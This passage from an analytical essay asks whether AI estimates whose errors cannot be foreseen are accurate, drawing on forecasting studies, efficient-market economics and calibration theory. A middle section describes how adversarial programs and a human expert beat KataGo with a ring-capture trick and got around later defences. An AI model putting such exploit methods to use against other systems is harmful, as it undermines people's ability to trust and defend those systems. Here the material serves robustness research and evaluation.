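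The AIA Forecaster makes this correction by raising the odds to the power 1.73. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. Likewise, 60% becomes 67%, 20% becomes 8%, and 50% stays the same. Statisticians call this a form of Platt scaling.

With this adjustment, the Brier score of the ten agents' average forecast on ForecastBench fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the AI was slightly less accurate than they were until its forecasts were adjusted with a fixed formula that uses no information about world events.

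This was a prediction about the errors, because the researchers took the power of 1.73 from earlier theoretical work and did not fit it to these questions. They also fitted the adjustment to an older set of questions and applied it to ForecastBench. This lowered the score to 0.1104, a smaller gain, but one made on questions they had not used to find the rule.

The superforecasters' median was also too cautious. In hindsight, the best power for their forecasts was 1.72, almost the same as the one used for the AI. A group's median or average can be too cautious even if every member is well calibrated. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify about 84%. Adjusting only the AI's forecasts would have exaggerated its lead over the superforecasters.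 With both adjusted, the AIA Forecaster was still slightly ahead.

Other models have had a different bias. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 past questions from Metaculus. On average, the models overestimated the events' probability by 7 to 14 percentage points. An observer could foresee the direction of that error without seeing the question or the forecast. These models are now old and had no access to news, so the size of their bias is weak evidence about current systems.

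### Less accurate models that still improve a forecast

The AIA Forecaster came fairly close to the market. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether much weaker forecasters could also help. Their four models were small (the largest had about 120 billion parameters) and could not search for news. Each received only the question, the date and the rules for deciding the answer.

The outside forecasts on the 4,974 questions were much more accurate than the models' forecasts. After a correction based on their earlier record, the outside forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best single model scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse, and the best combination of the four models was 15% worse. But adding the models' forecasts to the outside forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8–4.9%).

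The models therefore had combination value but no replacement advantage, because they were not more accurate than the outside forecast. Suppose a market forecast gives a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut and a model's estimate is 55%. The model's disagreement is informative if cuts happen less than 70% of the time when the market forecast is 70% and the model's estimate is lower. A model can be a poor forecaster overall and still tend to differ from the market in the right direction.

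A test for replacement advantage is therefore useful to someone who has to choose one forecast. Someone who can use a market price alongside the AI's forecast needs to know the combination value.

The value varied with the outside forecast. The table shows the largest groups of questions:

| Source of outside forecast | Outside forecast alone | With models added |
|---|---|---|
| **Polymarket** | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
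| **Manifold** | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| **ForecastBench crowd questions** | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| **INFER, a forecasting platform** | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| **Statistical models of US economic data** | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |

The improvement on Polymarket was small enough to be due to chance, but the other four improvements were not. The models also got less weight on questions that attracted more people. Their combined weight averaged 20% on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 3% on the quarter with the most. A busy market's price may already reflect most of the information in a small model's forecast. But participation wasn't assigned at random, so popular questions may differ in other ways.

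The gain needs confirmation. The improvement was similar on 1,173 later questions that the researchers set aside as a check (0.0023, compared with 0.0025 in the main test), but the confidence interval included zero. The questions were also about past events, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. All of the questions dated from at least a month after the models' stated training cutoffs, which reduces that risk but doesn't rule it out. Larger models with access to current news might add more because they know more, or less if they read the same news as the traders.

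The unforeseeable-error standard is usually applied to an AI that is more accurate than people. In this study, the market or crowd is more accurate than the AI, but the AI can partly correct it. Likewise, people who are less accurate than an AI may still improve its forecasts if their errors differ enough from the AI's.

### When people and AI err together

Spiro found that the errors of his three models had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But correlations between errors on yes-or-no questions are hard to interpret. Every forecaster's error is measured from the same outcome, 0 or 1, so the errors are correlated even when forecasters misjudge the chances independently.

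A second forecaster can be useful even when the two forecasters' errors are highly correlated. Suppose every event in a set has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each say either 40% or 60%, independently and with equal probability. Their misjudgements are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.96 because most of each error comes from whether the event happens. Each forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.26, and the average of their forecasts has an expected score of 0.255. The best possible expected score is 0.25, so averaging removes half of the avoidable error.

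A more informative test is to add a forecaster to a group or remove one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models, allowing more than one forecast from the same model. The best team had two from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on Metaculus' scale. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other. The test covered only 113 questions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

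This fits the diversity prediction theorem, since a group gains from disagreement among its members. A person working with an AI could be in Grok 4's position. She may be less accurate than both the AI and a second AI she might replace, and still contribute more than the second AI if her mistakes are different.

A superforecaster who makes the same mistakes as the AI can add little to its forecasts, however accurate she is. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance to events that happen 40% of the time, and superforecasters give them 8% or 12%, but which of the two they choose is unrelated to which events happen. The correction weight is then zero, and any average of the two forecasts is still about 30 points too low. The superforecasters would see nothing wrong with the AI's forecasts, because they share its error.

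Forecasts of AI progress seem to be a real example of AI and experts making the same error. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Asking superforecasters to check the AI's forecast would not have revealed the error, because they agreed with the forecast.

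Other people could have helped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. A check by AI experts would have been more useful on this subject than one by superforecasters, despite the superforecasters' better general record. Anyone who had noticed that forecasts of AI progress kept turning out too low could also have expected the next one to be too low, without knowing any mathematics.

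Even when people improve on a good forecast, shared errors make the evidence weaker than it looks. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races the day before the election. One race was undecided, but superforecasters stayed ahead under either outcome. They had been more confident than the market in the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won. But a single national swing towards the Democrats would have produced all four wins, so the result is closer to one success than to four independent ones.

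People's errors may also become more like an AI's if they consult it before making up their minds. Spiro looked for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and it covered a period when few forecasters used AI. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the models that were given an outside forecast became more accurate but lost about half of their combination value. If people respond the same way, an organisation that wants their forecasts to improve on an AI's should collect them before showing anyone the AI's forecasts.

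## Why unforeseeable errors do not show that a source is accurate

The top human forecasters couldn't have corrected AI's forecasts of AI progress, because they made the same mistake. If an observer can't correct a source even after seeing its estimates, the source is at least as accurate as the observer. But the source may still not be very accurate. For example, someone who knows nothing about medicine can't say whether a bad doctor's estimates will be too high or too low.

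Share prices, which Yudkowsky uses as his main comparison for an efficient AI, are the best-studied case. Economists have argued for decades about whether prices that nobody can predict must also be right.

### Unpredictable returns and correct prices

The fundamental value of a share is what its future dividends are worth today. Its return is what an investor gains from dividends and changes in price. From the 1960s onwards, economists found that returns were very hard to predict. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) recalls that Eugene Fama found in early work that the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged only 0.03 for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index.

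Many economists took such results as evidence that prices were close to fundamental value. In 1984 Shiller called this inference "one of the most remarkable errors in the history of economic thought". The tests compare today's price with a later price. Suppose a share worth 100 trades at 130 today and at 129 next month. Today's price is a good forecast of next month's price but a poor estimate of the share's value. Comparing the two prices reveals almost no error, because both are too high by nearly the same amount. As *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) points out, researchers can test whether prices are predictable by looking at profits, but to test whether prices match value they need a model of that value.

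*Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* (Summers, 1986) calculates how easily the usual tests would miss a badly mistaken market. In its example, prices typically differ from value by nearly 30%, and half of any such error disappears in about three years. These errors cause three-quarters of the monthly variance in returns, and real news causes the rest. Overpriced shares drift back down, so returns tend to be slightly worse after good months, but the correlation between successive months is only −0.008. With 50 years of monthly data, the standard error of that correlation (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 0.042, about five times as large. An economist would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the pattern.

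Summers then imagined an economist who knows the true value of shares. When prices are 28% too low, she can expect an extra return of 0.56% over the next month. But returns typically vary by about 6% from month to month, so after 50 years she would still have only about an even chance of showing that her knowledge predicts returns. If the pricing errors faded half as fast, her chance would be less than one in six. This weakens the evidence from professional fund managers, who as a group don't beat the market, because some of them might recognize mispriced shares and still have no way to prove it.

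Speculators are supposed to remove such errors by buying underpriced shares and selling overpriced ones, but Summers argues that they have as much trouble as economists finding the errors, and that betting on an error is risky even after they find one. Black (1986) adds in *Noise* that traders with good information can never be sure that the price doesn't already reflect it, so they limit their bets.

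Black suggested calling a market efficient if its prices are between half and twice fundamental value, and guessed that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time. By this standard, a market could be efficient even if a share worth 100 traded anywhere from 50 to 200. He admitted that the factor of two was arbitrary and that nobody can observe value directly.

Later estimates are of a similar size. *Black was right* (Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues, 2017) studied share indices, bonds, currencies and commodities, using some records going back about 200 years. Price movements tended to continue over periods of up to about two years and to reverse over longer ones. A simple model fitted to this pattern implies that prices typically differ from value by a factor of about 1.5. *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model* (Kurth, Majewski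 and Bouchaud, 2025) estimates that for share indices, trading unrelated to value or past trends causes price swings about four times as large as the swings in value. Both estimates depend on models in which prices return to a value that nobody observes, and most of the researchers work at a hedge fund.

Nicholas Barberis and Richard Thaler (2003), in *A Survey of Behavioral Finance*, separate two claims that people often confuse, that "prices are right" and that there is "no free lunch", meaning that no investment strategy reliably earns more than its risk justifies. If prices are right, there is no free lunch, but there may be no free lunch even when prices are badly wrong.

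One example is unusual because anyone could see the mistake. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public. It planned to give its shareholders 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share later that year. After the first day of trading, a Palm share cost $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142, but it cost $81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com's business was worth about minus $60 a share. To profit safely from this, a trader had to borrow Palm shares and sell them, but there were hardly any to borrow.

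Someone may therefore be able to foresee an error even if traders fail to profit from it. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that predicts unusual returns from information that still yields a profit after trading costs. It adds that the claim that a market is efficient is incomplete unless it specifies what information the traders have.

### The efficient-market reply

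Robert Stambaugh, commenting on Summers's paper, pointed out that such large errors should be easier to see in returns over longer periods. Summers's assumptions imply a correlation of −0.008 between successive monthly returns, but about −0.23 between successive five-year returns. However, 50 years contain only ten separate five-year periods, so the standard error of the five-year correlation is about 0.3.

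Economists looked for these reversals anyway. Fama and Kenneth French found correlations of about −0.25 to −0.4 for three- to five-year returns in US data from 1926 to 1985 (Fama 1991, *Efficient Capital Markets*). The evidence of strong reversals disappeared when they left out 1926–40.

Dividends predicted returns better. Returns tended to be higher after dividends had been high relative to prices, and this pattern explained about a quarter of the variance in returns over two to four years. Fama argues that such a pattern doesn't show that prices are wrong, because investors may reasonably demand higher returns at some times than at others. Suppose a share will be worth either 80 or 120 next year, with equal probability, and investors worried about a recession will pay only 90 for it. An observer can predict an average gain of 10, even though the investors know the odds. Their worry about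 a recession gives them a reason to pay less than the share's average value, just as the forecaster has a reason to underestimate on purpose when overestimates are worse for her.

In support of this explanation, Fama notes that the same variables predict returns on both shares and bonds, and that expected returns are high when business has been poor. Someone who believes in bubbles can reply that the same bubble may affect shares and bonds together. Fama leans towards thinking that the variation is rational, if it is real, but he doubts that tests can establish this, because any test of whether prices are right also tests the researcher's assumptions about what the right prices would be. He calls this the joint-hypothesis problem.

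Fama's argument makes it harder to infer that prices are wrong when returns are predictable, but it doesn't help to show that prices are right when returns are unpredictable.

Shiller instead compared prices with the dividends that companies later paid. If the price is the best forecast of the value of future dividends, that value equals the price plus an error uncorrelated with the price. The variance of the value is therefore the sum of the variances of the price and the error, so prices should vary less than the values they forecast. Shiller found that US share prices varied too much to pass this test. Similarly, an AI's estimates are miscalibrated if they vary more than the outcomes do. Fama considers such tests uninformative about efficiency because the early ones assumed that investors always demand the same return.

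Researchers can usually avoid this dispute when they test an AI, because they can compare its estimates with what happens, such as the price a house sells for or whether a patient recovers. They can't do this when the outcome is decades away or nobody can observe it. They can then check only whether the AI's later estimates differ predictably from its earlier ones, as He and colleagues did with language models. A model that starts with a wrong estimate and never changes it would pass that test.

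### Calibration without knowledge

Checking forecasts against real outcomes isn't always enough either. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but she has to know that frequency. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can predict each forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can stop Nature from matching the weather to the forecast this way by choosing at random between nearby forecasts. Nature may know the odds of each forecast, but not which one will be chosen.

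In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a separate record for each figure. Suppose these are two of her records:

| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days implied | Actual rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 9 |

It has rained on 3 more days than the forecasts of 40% implied, and on 1 fewer day than the forecasts of 50% implied. The forecaster now picks 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. If it rains, a forecast of 40% increases the error in the 40% record, while a forecast of 50% reduces the error in the 50% record. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. The error in the 40% record is three times as large, but she picks 40% only a third as often, so the expected effects on her total squared error almost cancel whether or not it rains.

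She can always find such a pair of neighbouring figures, or a figure whose record has no error. It can't rain less often than forecast when she says 0%, or more often than forecast when she says 100%, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between. Over time, her average miscalibration shrinks to about the spacing between the figures, and she can reduce it further with a finer scale. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that the general rate for such methods is one over the square root of the number of days, so halving the error takes about four times as long.

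This forecaster never looks at the sky, yet someone who checks only her long-run calibration can't distinguish her from a good meteorologist.

A stricter test would check calibration separately for different kinds of days. In Foster and Hart's artificial climate, odd days are wet and even days are dry, so the only correct forecasts under this test would be a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. The forecaster can pass by keeping separate records for the two kinds of day, and her forecasts will become nearly perfect.

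The test makes her accurate only because it uses a distinction that helps predict the outcome. If the observer instead grouped days by whether a coin had landed heads, she could pass by forecasting 50% every day. A forecaster who passes a set of tests has therefore predicted as well as someone could using the distinctions in those tests. If the observer doesn't know which distinctions help, a forecaster may be able to pass his tests with little accuracy.

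In later theorems, a sceptic can bet against the forecasts. If the sceptic fixes a betting strategy in advance, a forecaster who can randomize is able to stop the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich. A comparison with a better forecaster is harder to pass, because someone who always says 50% can be calibrated and still have a worse Brier score than someone who knows the odd-even pattern.

### Forecasts that no trader can exploit without limit

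*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) applies betting to mathematics. A statement such as "the billionth digit of π is 7" is already true or false, but someone who hasn't had time to calculate the digit can still give it a probability. Each day, a forecaster publishes probabilities for mathematical statements, and these serve as prices. If a statement's probability is 10%, a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true costs 10 cents.

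The traders are computer programs, and the time each takes to choose its trades on a given day can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it is consistent with what a program that keeps proving theorems has established so far. Garrabrant and colleagues call a forecaster a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. They show how to build one that simulates a growing list of traders and sets prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit.

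In the long run, such a forecaster's probabilities settle down and come to obey the laws of logic. If no quick program can predict the distant digits of π better than chance, the forecaster learns to give each digit that nobody has yet calculated about a 10% chance of being 7. A trader with little computing time can't improve on 10%, but a mathematician who has time to calculate the digit knows whether that is too high or too low. The forecaster's average Brier score on these statements would be 0.09, and hers would be 0.

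The guarantee sets no limit on how long any of this takes. A trader that makes a billion dollars and then stops winning has not exploited the forecaster, because its gains are limited. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's forecasts on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give a 99% chance to false statements every day for a million years. Knowing that a forecaster is a logical inductor doesn't let us infer its accuracy on any given date.

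The definition also depends on which traders are allowed. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) ranks markets by the kind of computer that fails to find a pattern in them. A market might be efficient with respect to simple programs with a fixed amount of memory, but not a general-purpose computer. An observer may be unable to foresee an error only because he can't do the calculation, as with the lottery that depends on the factors of a large number.

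### How many cases it takes to find a bias

If experts study an AI's past estimates and find no foreseeable error, there may be none, or the experts may have known too little or had too few cases to find one.

Suppose a price model's errors vary from house to house with a standard deviation of 20 (in thousands of dollars), and on average its estimates are too high by an amount b. The average error over n houses has a standard error of 20/√n. The usual test reports a bias when the average error is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an even chance of detecting the bias, we need b to equal 1.96 × 20/√n, so

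n = (1.96 × 20 / b)².

For an 80% chance, the formula uses 2.8 instead of 1.96. Summers's figure comes from the same formula. The standard error of a correlation is about 1/√n, so his test would need (1.96/0.008)² months of data, or about 5,000 years.

| Average bias | Share of squared error due to bias | Houses for an even chance | Houses for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | about 60 | about 125 |
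| 2 | 1% | about 380 | about 780 |
| 1 | 0.25% | about 1,540 | about 3,140 |

A study of 100 houses would therefore probably find a bias of 5 and probably miss a bias of 1. The smaller bias hardly affects the accuracy of a single estimate, but it can matter a lot to someone who relies on many. It would lead a lender with 10,000 houses as security to overvalue them by $10 million in total. If the other errors are independent, they largely cancel out and typically contribute only about $2 million.

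A small average bias can also hide a large one in a particular group, and an expert who suspects that group can find the error in a much smaller sample. Suppose the model is right on average for most houses but 20 too high for the one in 20 that has flooded before. Its average bias is then 1. An analyst who checks only the overall average would need about 3,300 houses for an 80% chance of detecting that bias. An appraiser who suspects that the model ignores floods would need only about 8 flooded houses, which a sample of 160 houses would contain on average. If she instead tested 20 different groups without suspecting any of them, she would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which would raise the number to about 15 flooded houses, or 300 houses in all.

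Checking probabilities for bias requires a large sample because each yes-or-no outcome provides little information. If an AI gives a 70% chance to events that happen 65% of the time, a test would need about 700 of those events to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 had 99 questions. Even if a bot had forecast 70% on all of them, a test could have reliably detected only a bias of about 13 percentage points or more.

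These calculations assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Shiller warns that hundreds of daily share prices can look like a lot of data when they cover only a few decades. If prices stay wrong for years, checking them every minute instead of every day adds little information. Similarly, if a house-price model missed a general rise in prices this year, all its estimates may be too low, and even 10,000 sales from this year can't show whether its estimates will be too low next year.

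An organisation can test how well its experts detect bias by secretly adding 5 to some of the AI's estimates and asking the experts to look for errors. If they miss the added bias, their failure to find any other bias of that size is weak evidence that none exists.

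## Errors brought out by opponents and by chosen questions

An appraiser who suspects that a price model ignores floods needs flooded houses to test it on. If the past cases include none, no analysis of them will reveal the error. But sometimes people can choose the cases. In a game, an opponent can steer play towards positions that an AI misjudges, and anyone who questions a language model can choose what to ask.

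### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations and estimates its chance of winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary practised only against fixed copies of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position.

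The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions where it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Playing without search, KataGo lost 247 of 250 games this way, even though it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in each game. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost every game.

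They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it found a different trick. It places a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it usually fails to do so in time. The trick also works on the original KataGo:

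| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 steps. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also returned to the last position KataGo could still have won in each of five games it had lost. Even with a billion steps, it chose a losing move in all five.

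KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost the ring.

The adversary itself ranked at about the level of a novice over 2,300 games on a public server. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

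KataGo is much harder to beat by ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone head start. 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that he avoided fights and protected his lead, that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and that few people had expected him to win. A player who knew the trick could beat a different version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

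### Repairs that new opponents get around

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries to test this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

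| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps | At 65,536 steps | Adversary's training compute, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Different network design | – | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the new program had little training, and most of the adversary's compute had gone into the earlier adversary it started from. The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, it won more than half its games against the new adversary when it searched enough. But KataGo still made mistakes that amateurs could avoid.

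A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could fix, or a huge number of faults. Tseng and colleagues' results fall somewhere in between. Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring, which people found easy to recognize but KataGo did not. One adversary used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

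Success against an old adversary is therefore weak evidence that a repair works. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network designs and reduced the original adversary's chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, not against an adversary trained to beat the new network.

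Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in another two-player game. They generally made programs harder to exploit, but an opponent trained against each finished program still learned to win more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reported more encouraging results in a small three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, where opponents trained against successive versions of a program did worse the longer the program had practised against itself. But this game has far fewer situations to learn than Go.

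The ring trick may still work on the best Go programs. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can now beat top programs by playing chaotically, as if they were fools, even after giving away nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks but describes no test of the claim.

### Which claim the Go results refute

The accuracy standard compares average errors, so the result depends on which games are included. KataGo's estimates of its own chances in the passing games would have a Brier score of about 0.98, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. KataGo clearly fails the standard on those games, but it may still pass on a mixture of games. Suppose its Brier score is 0.05 better than an expert's in ordinary games and 0.75 worse in games with a trick. It is then more accurate overall as long as fewer than one game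 in 16 involves a trick. That proportion is close to zero in games between people who have never heard of the trick, but every game against Pelrine can involve it.

People disagree about whether KataGo is "superhuman" because it's far better than any person at ordinary Go but loses to people who are free to choose a strategy for beating it.

A claim that meets the unforeseeable-error standard is easier to refute, because the AI's errors must cancel out in every kind of case the observer can recognize, however rare. Ring positions are one such kind, and KataGo is known to overestimate its chances in them. Pelrine could foresee this error before the game began. An amateur who had never heard of the trick could correct the estimate on sight, by noticing that KataGo was about to lose a large group of stones. A professional who followed KataGo's ordinary games might have had nothing to correct.

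Amateurs knew enough to spot the error long before anyone found the trick, but they lacked the positions in which it appears. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the error since KataGo's release in 2019, although many players had used the program. The formula E[Y − f | H] = 0 averages over cases that arise and places no condition on positions that never do. An AI can therefore meet the standard for years and fail it as soon as an opponent changes which cases arise, even though neither the AI nor the observers' knowledge of Go has changed.

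The results also show a limit to Yudkowsky's advice to treat a chess program's strange move as a sign that you have missed something. The advice is good in ordinary games, but an amateur who sees KataGo let a ring of its stones be captured is right to think the program has made a mistake.

Choosing cases by their outcome makes a test unfair, as with the days that broke temperature records. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the adversary's strategy first, and the adversary then won new games.

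### Finding an error without knowing the answer

In the passing games, the adversary's estimate of its own chance of winning was 98.6%, and KataGo's was above 99.5%. Only one could win, so the two estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to more than 198%. Someone who knew nothing about Go could tell that at least one was badly wrong, but not which.

This is a consistency check. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks for AI systems that surpass people. The checks are useful when nobody knows the right answer or when the outcome is years away.

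In one example from *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described a student preparing for an exam and asked GPT-5.4 for the chance that the student would pass. The model's estimate was 72%. When they asked separately for the chance that the student would not pass, its estimate was 20%. Someone who could bet at these odds could buy a contract on each outcome for a total of 92 cents, and one of the two would be certain to pay $1.

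Let f₁ and f₂ be the two answers, and let Y be 1 if the student passes and 0 otherwise. The two residuals add up to

(Y − f₁) + (1 − Y − f₂) = 1 − f₁ − f₂.

Y cancels out, so the sum is always 0.08, and the answers are on average 4 percentage points too low. An observer who knows nothing about the student can add 4 points to each, giving 76% and 24%. This lowers the total squared error by 0.0032 whether or not the student passes. In general, splitting the gap equally lowers the total squared error by half the square of the gap.

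The improvement is certain only for the two answers taken together. If the student's true chance of passing is 60%, the first answer was already too high, and raising it to 76% makes it worse. The observer can tell whether the answers are too high or too low on average, but not whether either one is.

An AI can also pass the check without any knowledge of the subject, for example by answering 50% to every question. Raw AI forecasts lean towards 50%, and the check doesn't detect this either, because forecasts of 80% and 20% add up to 100% even if the true chances are 90% and 10%.

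Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested how much consistency helps when the outcomes are known. They took questions from ForecastBench and added related ones, including opposites and chains in which each event implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so the first event can't be more likely than the second. A system based on GPT-5.1 forecast all of them, and the researchers then tried several ways of reconciling its answers:

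| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Inconsistencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | all |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | all |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | 83–86% |
| Average ten runs of the original system | −6.6% | 42–53% |

Two methods made the forecasts fully consistent, yet one improved accuracy and the other worsened it. The most accurate method left some inconsistencies. It did better largely because it used the reasoning behind the forecasts. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%.

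### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models from eight developers about 60 invented situations like the exam, including a new exercise routine and a shop's plan to sell online. For each situation, they added the model's estimates of the chances of success and failure, then subtracted 100. The average score was positive for 14 models, ranging from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a question stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and scored zero.

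Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic, but the sign depends only on whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100%. GPT-5.4 scored about 10, yet in one set of runs its average answers were 54.2% for success and 55.5% for failure. If half of such plans succeed, it overstated failure slightly more than success. Nobody can check this, because the situations are invented and have no true outcomes. A model that gives 80% for success and 20% for failure scores zero because its answers add up to 100%, even if only 60% of such plans succeed.

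The tilt is still a real and predictable error. Before seeing GPT-5.4's answers to a new pair of questions like these, someone who knows its score can expect them to be about 5 points too high on average, but she can't say which answer is more overstated.

The researchers also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama compare this fall, which they give as 3.6 points, with the score of 10 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But the two numbers measure different things, since the score would have fallen by 7 points if the answers to both questions had fallen by 3.5. They do report that the estimates still tilted in the same direction after the warning.

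The tilt seems to depend partly on how developers train a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this later training and found that the score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. To predict the tilt, an observer therefore needs to know which model she is using, because assuming that language models are optimistic would mislead her about some of them.

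### A definition of exploitable error

Any Go program that plays imperfectly would lose to an opponent with unlimited computing power, so we learn little from knowing that some opponent can beat it. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. They also ask whether an ordinary player could do better than the program at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer. This separates the work of finding a position the program misplays from the skill needed to see the mistake.

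The same distinctions apply to estimates. An AI's error is exploitable, relative to an observer, a set of cases and a search budget, if the observer can use that budget to find a rule that selects cases from the set and correctly predicts the direction of the AI's average error on them. The observer must fix the rule before seeing the outcomes, and it must work on new cases. In symbols, with s equal to +1 if the rule predicts that the AI's estimate is too low and −1 if it predicts that it is too high,

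E[s · (Y − f) | the rule selects the case] ≥ α,

where α is the smallest average error that matters to the observer. Multiaccuracy uses a similar formula but averages over all cases, so errors in small groups hardly count. Here they count in full, because someone who can choose the cases can choose only those.

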